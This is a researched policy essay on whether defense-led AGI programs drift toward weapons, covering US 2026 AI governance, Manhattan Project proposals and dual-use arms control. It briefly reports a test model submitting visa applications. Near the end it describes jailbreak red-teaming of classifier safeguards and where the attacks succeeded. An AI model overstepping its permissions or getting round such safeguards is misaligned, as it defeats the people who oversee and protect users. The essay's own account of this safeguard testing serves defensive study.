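# Mission drift toward weapons in defense-led AGI programs

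## What a defense-led AGI program is and what mission drift means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess engine beats every human player but can do nothing else, whereas an AGI could play chess, write the engine, draft a contract and plan a laboratory experiment. The exact threshold is unsettled, partly because people can disagree about how many tasks "nearly all" requires, and partly because matching a typical office worker is much easier than matching the best specialist in every field. Superintelligence usually means something more capable than AGI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes a company founder who describes it as intelligence surpassing the best human minds in virtually every field.

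An AGI would help almost every part of a state, including the armed forces, so governments have reason to want one. In 2024, a commission advising the US Congress proposed a national project to acquire one. The concern about mission drift is that if defense or intelligence agencies ran such a program, its work would shift over the years toward battlefield, cyber and strategic weapons, even if its founders had promised something much broader.

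Some historical cases also support the opposite expectation. The US Defense Department paid for GPS and for the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and civilians now use GPS and the internet far more than soldiers do. Precise definitions help in weighing the cases on either side.

### Who runs the program

In a state AGI program, a government funds the development of AGI and directs the work. Buying a company's finished models or regulating the company does not count. A defense-led AGI program is a state program whose budget, goals and access rules come mainly from military or intelligence agencies. Having some military customers is not enough, because nearly every large public research effort has them.

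Suppose a science ministry pays for an AGI program's computers, a board of scientists sets its goals, and the navy applies for computing time in the same queue as oceanographers. In a defense-led program, a defense ministry would control the money and set the goals, and the oceanographers would have to apply for security clearances to take part. The two programs could share a building, a staff and even a model, but the defense ministry could turn the oceanographers away, while the navy could only lobby the science ministry.

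Some real institutions are hard to classify. The US Energy Department funds civilian physics and also maintains the country's nuclear warheads, so whether a program inside it is defense-led depends on which office is in charge. The ARPANET was a defense program judged by its budget, which came from a defense agency, but it hardly looked like one judged by access, since university researchers did much of the design and published it openly.

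### What counts as drift

Mission drift is a lasting shift of an organization's actual work away from its stated purpose, whether or not anyone rewrites that purpose. The phrase is common in writing about charities and small-loan banks. For example, a lender that sets out to serve the very poor may find that a few large loans cost less to manage than many tiny ones, and end up with middle-class customers without anyone intending it or changing the stated purpose.

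Mission drift is lasting, so a temporary change of work during an emergency doesn't count. If an observatory's astronomers spend two years of a war on radar and then return to astronomy, the observatory has only interrupted its work.

It makes sense to accuse a defense-led AGI program of drifting toward weapons only if its founding purpose was wider than weapons. People often say "drift" about programs that were military from the start. The US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942 to build an atomic bomb, and the project built one. Many people have objected to that, but their objection is to the purpose. The same would hold for an AGI program whose founding law named weapons as its aim. A wider founding purpose is realistic because defense agencies do sponsor general research, and a program to build a system meant to do nearly everything could easily be given a broadly worded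 purpose.

Mission drift is also often confused with ordinary later use of civilian work by the military. Number theorists worked for centuries without thinking about secret messages, and every modern army now uses their results to encrypt its communications, but this doesn't mean that mathematics departments drifted. Similarly, an air force that reads the public weather forecast has not changed the weather service. Drift would begin if the air force started choosing which regions the service's satellites watched, and kept doing so.

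Mission drift can take a program away from weapons as well as toward them. The Defense Department began GPS in 1973 for military navigation, with weapons in mind, and for years deliberately degraded the civilian signal. President Clinton ended that practice in May 2000. GPS is now a public utility that the military still runs.

A stated purpose can also be too broad to drift from. A program meant to "lead the world in AI" could move entirely from finding cancer drugs to guiding missiles without contradicting that purpose. For such programs, the founding statement is nearly useless as a baseline, so evidence of drift has to come from the work they do.

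### Four signs of drift

Outsiders can look for drift in a program's budget shares, who writes its requirements, who may see its results, and what its developers train the models to do. These can show drift only if outsiders compare the same program at two dates.

**Budget shares.** The most obvious measure of drift is the share of spending that goes to weapons, but this is hard to calculate for AI because the largest single cost is often training one general model that every user shares. Suppose a program spends $10 billion in its first year: $6 billion on shared training, $3 billion on adapting the model for civilian uses and $1 billion on adapting it for weapons. Weapons take 10% of the total, but 25% of the money that can be assigned to a use. Some years later the budget is $40 billion, with $25 billion for shared training, $6 billion for civilian uses and $9 billion for weapons. Weapons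 now take 22.5% of the total and 60% of the assignable money. An agency could honestly publish either figure, but only the second shows that weapons have overtaken civilian work. Civilian spending has also doubled, so defenders who say civilian work has grown and critics who say the program has shifted toward weapons can both be right. The same shares are worth calculating for computing time and senior researchers' hours, which may be scarcer than money.

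One sign of mission drift is a change in who writes the requirements, the written statements of what a system must be able to do. Engineers test against these, so a program's work can change before its budget does. If next year's milestone changes from predicting how proteins bind to identifying vehicles in drone video, researchers will reorganize around the new test well before the change shows up in spending. Some military requirements also help civilians. A hospital, for example, benefits from a model that an enemy cannot easily tamper with. A better sign of drift is therefore whose requirement gives way when a military one and a civilian one conflict.

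**Who may see the results.** Mission drift is a concern when weapons teams keep access to results that civilian scientists lose. Secrecy alone is weak evidence of drift. Companies keep the weights of their best models (the numbers that store what a model has learned) from rivals, and a civilian agency would have good reason to withhold a recipe for a pathogen. Access deserves more attention than the other signs because outsiders can no longer check an agency's budget lines and requirements once it classifies them.

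**What the developers train the models to do.** Developers choose which tasks a model is rewarded for during training and which requests it learns to refuse, and those choices affect its behavior wherever it is used. Rockets and reactors have no close parallel to this. The alignment target of an AI system is what its developers train it to follow, such as a commander's orders, the law, or a written set of values. Given an unlawful order to cut off a city's electricity, a model trained to obey commanders would comply, while one trained to follow the law would refuse. A program could therefore drift by retraining the same general model to obey commanders, even if its budget, requirements and access rules stayed the same. Outsiders who can query successive versions can test for this change, though models do not always behave as their developers intended.

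The four signs also help distinguish drift from the two cases described above that are confused with it. In a program that was military from the start, most of the signs point to weapons from the first day. When an army later uses a program's results from outside, the signs don't change. In a drifting program, they shift toward weapons over time. A change in one sign for one year is weak evidence of drift, because budgets jump in any crisis.

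### Where things stand in December 2026

The US government has no single AGI project, and companies build the frontier models, meaning the most capable ones of their time. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, attributes the American lead in AI to "the enormous talent and innovation of our AI industry" and to light regulation. The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. The military buys models under contract terms that it has fought over with its suppliers, and the Commerce Department manages a voluntary review of new models. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the review has already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

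A US federal program labeled "super intelligence" need not involve superintelligence, or even AGI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the order covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged. The existing legal definition, which CounselStack reproduces, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set, so it includes spam filters.

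The order gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). On December 6, Giella found some agencies still writing "AI", although Trump had called people who do not use the new term "the enemy".

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026, is the body that comes closest to defense leadership of American AI policy. It is under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies. According to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), Trump asked it to bring the work of federal agencies together so that the country "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", while looking after Americans' interests and improving their lives.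 This purpose is so broad that it would be hard to tell if the Force had departed from it.

The Force reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists three vice chairs: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary also have seats. One sentence of the charter calls for both plans against AI-enabled threats to society and "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Clayton, who has called AI a national security issue, said that "the risk of not being first is high".

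None of this makes the Force a defense-led AGI program. It coordinates policy and does not build models. Its leadership is mixed, with two of the three vice chairs from civilian agencies, and Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Still, the previous "AI czar," David Sacks, was a venture capitalist, and the job now belongs to an intelligence chief who will lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) observed in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

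The change is easiest to see in access to information. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15, and assigned Michael to build a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and other problems. The first case was a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. A Pentagon official is thus designing the channel through which the government learns what goes wrong inside civilian companies. An early-warning system for hacks is sensible, and a defense official may be well placed to build it. Whether it shifts access toward the military depends on which agencies can read the reports.

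The Force's powers are the largest unknown. Its leaders told companies that late notification and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", but it is unclear what they could do to a company that ignored them. Participants discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) described the Force as concentrating on current law to get companies to behave responsibly. Kupor told Curi that outside audits and direct reports to company boards carry serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of ordinary government oversight. Nobody has yet tested this theory of how voluntary promises become binding on an AI company.

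SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September. On December 3, they made more specific promises, agreeing with the Force to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, all by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. The companies still largely set their own requirements. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish.

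The Force has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers. One of its three areas is "biosecurity and dual-use applications", where dual-use means usable for both civilian and military ends. Adopting the charter started a 120-day period (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), which ends around February 12, 2027. Kupor suggested in October that regulation might be divided among several agencies, but it was then too early to know what the group would recommend. It is unclear whether the coordinating role belongs to the office of the Director of National Intelligence or to Clayton personally. If it belongs to the office, it will pass to successors who may have spent their careers in intelligence.

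## Military superiority as the founding reason for a national AGI project

The reason a government gives for a large research program influences who pays for it, which laws it can use and how people judge whether it worked. If a government wants AGI in order to stay ahead of a rival's armed forces, the defense ministry is an obvious sponsor, wartime procurement powers become an option, and success means building AGI first. If it mainly wants to stop spies from stealing dangerous models, or to keep the models under control, it might prefer a regulator or a science agency, and the program could succeed in a year when it trained nothing new. These differences could exist even if the two programs hired the same researchers and bought the same chips.

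### The commission's "Manhattan Project-like program"

The best-known American proposal comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congress created the commission in 2000, while debating China's entry into world trade bodies, because it wanted to monitor both China and the executive branch, commission member Michael Kuiken said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved, made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win the race to AGI.

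The commission defined AGI as systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain and surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to the ability of a competent office worker.

The commissioners gave their reasons in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), arguing that whichever country leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power and collect economic benefits for decades. They said China's progress could threaten American economic and military leadership and weaken deterrence in the Pacific. They also listed military uses for which China was developing AI, including autonomous vehicles and drones, battlefield decision-making, and "cognitive warfare", which means influencing how an enemy thinks. The commission therefore wanted AGI for national power in general, including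 prosperity.

The chapter's findings don't clearly show an emergency. The commission found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and described China's results as mixed. Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the country should nevertheless assume China could surprise it at any time, and should not rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. This is a sensible precaution, but no evidence about China's actual progress could weaken the argument for it.

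The commission did not name an agency to run the program, and Kuiken told Axios that it had left the design to the executive branch. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the money to fund them. By the definition used here, the proposed program is not yet defense-led, because a president could place it in the Energy Department as easily as in the Pentagon. The recommendation does not address civilian use, such as who could use the finished system or when. When Axios asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way and said, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week."

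### The DX rating

The defense secretary is the only official with a specified job in the commission's plan. The secretary would give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority the US military can put on an order.

The legal basis is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President require companies to accept and perform contracts for approved defense and energy programs ahead of other work (*Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules). The Commerce Department administers the system. The Defense Department uses two ratings, which its priorities manual (2002) labels "critical to national defense" (DO) and "highest national defense urgency" (DX). Most defense contracts are rated DO. Only the defense secretary or the deputy secretary can approve a DX rating.

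Ratings matter only when a supplier cannot meet everyone's delivery dates. Suppose a factory can build 10 large electrical transformers by June. The AGI project has ordered 7 with a DX rating, a naval base has ordered 4 with a DO rating, and a city utility has ordered 5 with no rating. The project gets its 7, the base gets 3 and the utility gets none. The same rule applies to the factory's own suppliers at every level of the supply chain.

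A DX rating doesn't make something a weapon. The DX programs listed by the Department of Defense (2011) included Trident submarine missiles, Minuteman III missiles and the B-2 bomber, but also the President's aircraft and mine-resistant vehicles. The rating would still tie an AGI program to the Pentagon, since the program's managers would have to keep persuading the defense secretary that their work was among the most urgent in national defense. Civilian agencies can have similar powers. The health department, for example, can set priorities for ventilators and other medical supplies, according to a guide for industry published by NDIA, a defense industry association. Congress could give a science agency similar power over chips, but the commission chose the military route.

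### Aschenbrenner's "The Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm, predicted a government AGI program five months before the commission proposed one. In *The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that it would exist in some form by 2027 or 2028. He stressed that this was a prediction, but also argued there was no better option.

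He expects AGI to lead soon to superintelligence, which would overturn the military balance within years and probably make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. A lead of a few months might decide a war. He argues that startups could not protect such a system from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command it. The government would therefore have to take charge, and AGI would turn out to be "more like nukes than the internet".

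Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project is mostly military, but he also thinks the threat of theft is enough by itself to require one. Someone who doubts that a few months' lead could decide a war might still accept his conclusion because of espionage, though a program built to prevent theft would not need to replace the arsenal.

Aschenbrenner compares the government's relationship with AI companies to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and he does not expect the army to employ AI researchers directly. Cloud companies, AI companies and the government might form a joint venture, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would fund the project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. He admits that this gives companies an unusually large role in developing a weapon of mass destruction, since private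 firms help make parts of nuclear weapons but the government never lets them possess a complete one.

Aschenbrenner is more explicit than the commission about civilian use. In his plan, the government would keep the military uses, and companies would develop the rest once "the initial peril has passed". His model is Boeing, which built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. This is a fair precedent for military work that led to a large civilian industry. But he gives no test for when the peril has passed, and the officials best placed to judge would be running a defense project and have reasons to see continuing danger.

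Part of the forecast has not come true so far. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found that by May 2026 the AI companies had not merged, Congress had not spent trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028, so these predictions could still come true. The administration's policy since then also differs from the forecast. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that when the administration announced its accord with AI companies in September, the Vice President praised working with the companies instead of regulating them.

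### Centralizing for safety

Some people see a single government project mainly as a way to avoid a disaster. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) asks what would make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the US should centralize AGI development. It proposes a board of technical experts, with binding authority from Congress, that could refuse to let the project train a new model. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, the project would stop unless its developers could make a positive case that continuing was safe. Its leaders could also give up on building AGI quickly if the evidence suggested that nobody could do so safely.

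Hastings-Woodhouse's design differs most clearly from Aschenbrenner's in a case that Aschenbrenner imagines. The project's safety measurements look ambiguous, and a three-month delay might resolve the ambiguity, but intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner wants a serious chain of command to weigh the two dangers. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the board could stop the training run even if the commanders wanted to continue.

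The two reasons overlap in practice. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a US project's ultimate goal would probably be to reach AGI before the country's adversaries, and she agrees that stopping autocracies from dominating the world with AI should be a key priority. She cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to keep states from stealing their models without government help. Her model for emergency reporting is CRITIC, a channel for urgent intelligence that the National Security Agency operated. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

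A safety-first project would thus still depend on intelligence agencies, but as guards and messengers. It could also use the same emergency law, the Defense Production Act. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the act might let the President compel companies to accept contracts and direct enough computing power to the project to shut down frontier training elsewhere, although lawyers dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts. An outsider could not infer a program's purpose from its use of the act, and the board's power to say no would be better evidence.

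### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Kuiken told Axios that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program were both contracts with industry. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, say they think the differences between the two are more important. They note that each cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year, or roughly $100 billion in today's terms. The military ran the Manhattan Project in secret to build one thing. Apollo was a public, civilian program, and its guidance and propulsion technology had both military and civilian uses.

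They argue that AGI will be useful in so many fields that a country gains most by spreading it through its economy, and that a secret military project would slow this spread and erode public trust. They cite nuclear power as a warning. By their count it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but it lost public support partly because people associated it with bombs. They also fear a race to build power plants and data centers, which China excels at. An Apollo-style program would instead fund uses such as health care, education and cyber defense, along with safety research and alternatives to today's AI methods.

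Chessen and Martell's argument depends on AGI not being a "wonder weapon". If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of months could be decisive, a country that spread AI widely but came second might not enjoy the benefits. Otherwise, a secret project would give up much of the economic gain for a military edge it never gets. The answer depends on how quickly a lead in AI turns into usable military power and how long rivals take to catch up, which neither side can settle by pointing to the 1940s or the 1960s.

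The nuclear comparison also raises a problem for Aschenbrenner's "sane chain of command". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) notes that the US President alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Polls show most Americans are uncomfortable with this, members of Congress have proposed limits on first use, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. She thinks the comparison is a useful warning against giving enormous responsibility to single individuals, including the heads of AI companies. Moving control of AGI from a chief executive to a president could leave the same problem in place. Aschenbrenner relies on Congress, the courts and officers who refuse illegal orders to restrain the government, so they would need a real role in decisions about the system.

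Gibbons also identifies a limit of the comparison: a nuclear launch kills directly, whereas the harm from a released AI model comes later, when people misuse it. Command over a single decision is therefore a poor guide to controlling a technology that millions of people use.

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, objects to the goal of building AGI. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called an AGI race a "suicide race" the day after the commission published its report. He argues that a system better than people at every kind of thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself rapidly, and that nobody knows how to control such a system. He claims that experts agree on this, but Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes the danger seriously, finds little scientific consensus about how hard control will be. Tegmark's objection would also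 apply to a civilian AGI program. His alternative is "Tool AI", meaning powerful systems that stay under human control, and his list of uses for it includes defense, so avoiding AGI would not necessarily mean avoiding weapons.

### Restatements since 2025

The commission's later work has put less weight on reaching AGI first. In 2025 it called for a large national initiative that centered on quantum technology and also named AI (Breaking Defense, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, 2025). *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper by its research staff, keeps the 2024 definition of AGI but warns that China could build an advantage by using open AI models throughout its factories and collecting the data, even if the US succeeds in limiting its access to advanced chips. That warning is much closer to Chessen and Martell's concern with spreading the technology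 than to a race for one decisive system. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published in November with Kuiken now as vice chair, devotes its technology chapters to China's use of data and its effort to control every layer of AI from chips to models.

Others have made the Manhattan Project comparison more military. In CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen, a defense scholar, propose that the Army help build data centers and power plants and protect them from spies. Reservists could provide extra construction labor. These are supporting jobs, like the Army's role at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and Kwon and Jensen expect much of the infrastructure to be commercial. But they also want AI "to change the force", with the Army becoming the first service to use AI agents at scale, including in planning and in "fires",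 the military term for artillery and other strikes.

The White House gives a broader reason. On its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, it promises "economic and security rewards" to whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem. The flagship program listed there is the Genesis Mission, a scientific effort involving 15 federal agencies, although its founders have compared it to the Manhattan Project.

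### From a military reason to a weapons mission

A project with a military purpose can have a civilian sponsor. The United States went to the moon to beat the Soviet Union, but gave the job to NASA, a civilian agency. The commission's goal of beating China is compatible with either a civilian or a military sponsor.

Most of the work could be general even under a defense sponsor. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making it look too harmful to the attacker or unlikely to succeed, and a rival might be deterred by knowing that the US had the most capable general model. Suppose a deterrence program spent $50 billion a year, including $45 billion on chips, electricity and training a general model. Its researchers would do much the same work as those at a civilian project, though competition with the rival would affect them, mainly by making their work more secret and rushed.

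Deterrence works only if the rival believes the US could use the capability. A model that is excellent at biology and software might convince few Chinese generals until someone connected it to a weapon or demonstrated it in a military exercise. So the sponsor would have a good reason to ask for military applications, and could do so without changing the project's founding purpose.

Building weapons would not count as mission drift in Aschenbrenner's project, since he expects it to remake US forces. The commission's program could drift toward weapons, because its stated goal is to acquire AGI and its reasons include prosperity. The pressure to drift would probably be strongest once the program had a useful general model and had to decide which applications to pay for first. Aschenbrenner's first priorities are defenses against superhuman hacking, engineered pathogens, and drone swarms that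 could attack the nuclear deterrent. Hospitals and power companies would also benefit from better defenses against hackers and pathogens, provided the sponsor let them use the results.

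## Whether general-purpose AI can be kept apart from military uses

A program's managers can share some results with hospitals and reserve others for the armed forces only if they can tell the two apart. Governments have decades of practice separating civilian and military uses of nuclear technology, where one plant can make fuel for a reactor or for a bomb. AI is harder to divide because a hospital and an air force can use the same general model with the same weights.

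### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, yet states have agreed on limits for some but not others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe explain much of the difference by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

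Physical features can distinguish military technology from civilian technology. A battleship's large guns and heavy armor mark it as military, whereas a spacecraft's net for clearing debris closely resembles a weapon for disabling satellites. It also helps if the military version needs different factories, if the armed forces deploy it differently, and if conversion takes long enough for others to notice. In the 1970s, civilian launch centers in the US and the Soviet Union had rockets standing above ground, so they looked nothing like missile silos, although both used the same technology.

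Integration matters because inspectors also see things unrelated to the treaty they are checking. If a treaty limited armed drones, inspectors would have to visit civilian drone factories, where they could learn how a country makes its other drones and copy the designs of its commercial ones. Nuclear plants are more isolated. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but mentioned no danger to their defenses. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow check that West Germany was not building a bomb.

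The two properties combine as follows, with examples from the 24 technologies that Vaynman and Volpe examined.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Nuclear fuel: states need intrusive inspections and can accept them |
| **Wide use** | Warships: states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections | Modern drones, cyber weapons, satellites: almost no agreements |

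The best evidence for the theory comes from the last years of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on detailed inspections of missiles but failed to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a full ban would be impossible to verify because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites, and that inspections might reveal too much. But officials who opposed a treaty for other reasons could have used verification as an excuse, and Vaynman and Volpe accept that politics and the balance of power also matter.

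Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the technologies that are hardest to control, and conclude that attempts to do so will face "insurmountable challenges". Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones from outside, so an inspector would need access to their inner workings. States would refuse, fearing that this would reveal secrets about everything else that runs on the same technology.

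That conclusion is about agreements between rivals. A country that wants to separate its own civilian and military work has an easier task, because it can use citizens with security clearances as auditors. They could examine a model without revealing its secrets to an enemy, but they would still have to know what to look for.

### How far reactor fuel is from a bomb

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most reactors need 3 to 5%, and weapons designers want about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by separating uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238, leaving depleted uranium, or "tails", which still contains a little uranium-235.

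Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235 from natural uranium at 0.711%, leaving 0.3% in the tails. Because the process conserves uranium, the plant needs (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 218 kg of natural uranium, of which 217 kg becomes tails.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. They give uranium at concentration x a value per kilogram of V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)). The work is the value of the product plus the value of the tails, minus the value of the starting material:

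V(0.9) + 217.25 × V(0.003) − 218.25 × V(0.00711) ≈ 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 ≈ 193 units

Most of the enrichment work is done before the uranium leaves the civilian range. Suppose the plant stops at 4.5%, a normal level for reactor fuel. By the same formula, each kilogram takes 6.23 units. Making 1 kg of 90% uranium requires 21.4 kg of this fuel, and producing that fuel takes about 133 units, or 69% of the total. The plant could also run the second stage less thoroughly, leaving tails at 0.711% and reusing them as natural uranium. It would then need 23.6 kg of reactor fuel, which takes 147 units, or 76% of the total.

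| Uranium-235 | Amount needed to make 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 units | 0% |
| 4.5% | 21.4 kg | 133 units | 69% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 units | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 units | 98% |

(These figures assume 0.3% tails throughout.)

The last steps of enriching uranium to weapons grade are easy because the plant has already discarded most of the uranium. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a tonne of natural uranium yields 120–130 kg of reactor fuel or 5.6 kg of weapons-grade material, which is why enrichment plants are so tightly supervised. The physicist Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), finds that the centrifuges needed to fuel one large reactor could instead supply at least 15 bombs a year.

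The line between reactor fuel and bomb fuel can be crossed, but inspectors can measure which side of it a sample is on. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that samples the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took at Iran's Fordow plant in January 2023 contained particles with up to 83.7% uranium-235. Iran had to account for that measurement, and said that "unintended fluctuations" may have occurred.

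Inspectors can check only what they can reach. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, but Iran kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the US bombed in June 2025. Murphy's *Checking Iran's Enriched Uranium Stock Is Long Overdue, IAEA Report Says* reports that the agency described a check of the stockpile as "long overdue". In November 2026, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* reported no change at the bombed sites. Iran had also still not let anyone inspect an enrichment plant it had declared at Isfahan.

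### What an auditor could measure in a model

The amount of computing used to train a model looks most like separative work, the measure of effort needed to enrich uranium. It is a single number that an auditor could estimate from a data center's chips and electricity bills. A model trained with a lot of computing is probably capable, but that amount doesn't show whether anyone will use the model for medicine or for war.

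Military adaptation may be a better place to look for a threshold. Suppose a state program spends 100 million chip-hours training a general model, and another million adapting it to find vehicles in drone video. Measured in chip-hours, the general model is 99% of the way to the military one. In relative terms, that leaves it only slightly further from the military model than 60% uranium is from a bomb. The larger difference is that uranium has to pass through a known range of concentrations to become a weapon, while the same million chip-hours could have taught the model to find stranded hikers. An auditor would have to read the training data to know which it was.

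An auditor could also test what the model can do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes a test in which the models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use this virus to carry genes into cells. The models beat specialized protein models, though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The company saw promise for gene therapy and a risk that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Tests can therefore show that a model has become dangerous, but not whether it will be used for medicine or for weapons.

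Another difference is that AI models can be copied. Uranium diverted from a plant leaves a gap in the accounts, because the amounts going in and coming out must match. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing.

Usage records may be the closest equivalent to the samples that inspectors collect. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. An auditor with similar records from a state program could see whether engineers were asking about civilian or military projects. Such an audit would fail in the most important case if the armed forces ran their own copy of the model on a classified network and kept the records themselves.

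### One model under two names

Anthropic already separates uses of a single model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products, released on November 9, as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organizations that do cyber defense or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

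Anthropic explained the mechanism in June, when it released the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable. If a request seems to involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user learns of the switch. More than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch, and in those sessions Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos.

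In early tests, the safeguards kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, although those tests included no attempts to get around the safeguards. Outside hackers then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests, and found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test.

The arrangement also depends on the substitute model being too weak to help with high-risk requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete them. But substitute models also improve. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), by the software blogger paddo, draws on the technical documentation for the next pair of models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the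 substitute model.

The separation also makes AI less useful to innocent users. Anthropic initially sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, because it preferred overly broad safeguards to a delayed release. By paddo's reading, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

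Access therefore separates Fable from Mythos, and it can be divided quite finely. Anthropic's June plan for biologists removed the biology and chemistry safeguards and left the cyber ones in place. A state program could similarly give a hospital, a power company and a navy different permissions on one model. Vaynman and Volpe recommend a similar approach for technologies in the worst corner of their table, managing behavior instead of limiting capabilities. They warn that states following this approach can respond only after the damage is done. Classifiers do better because they can stop a request before the model answers it.

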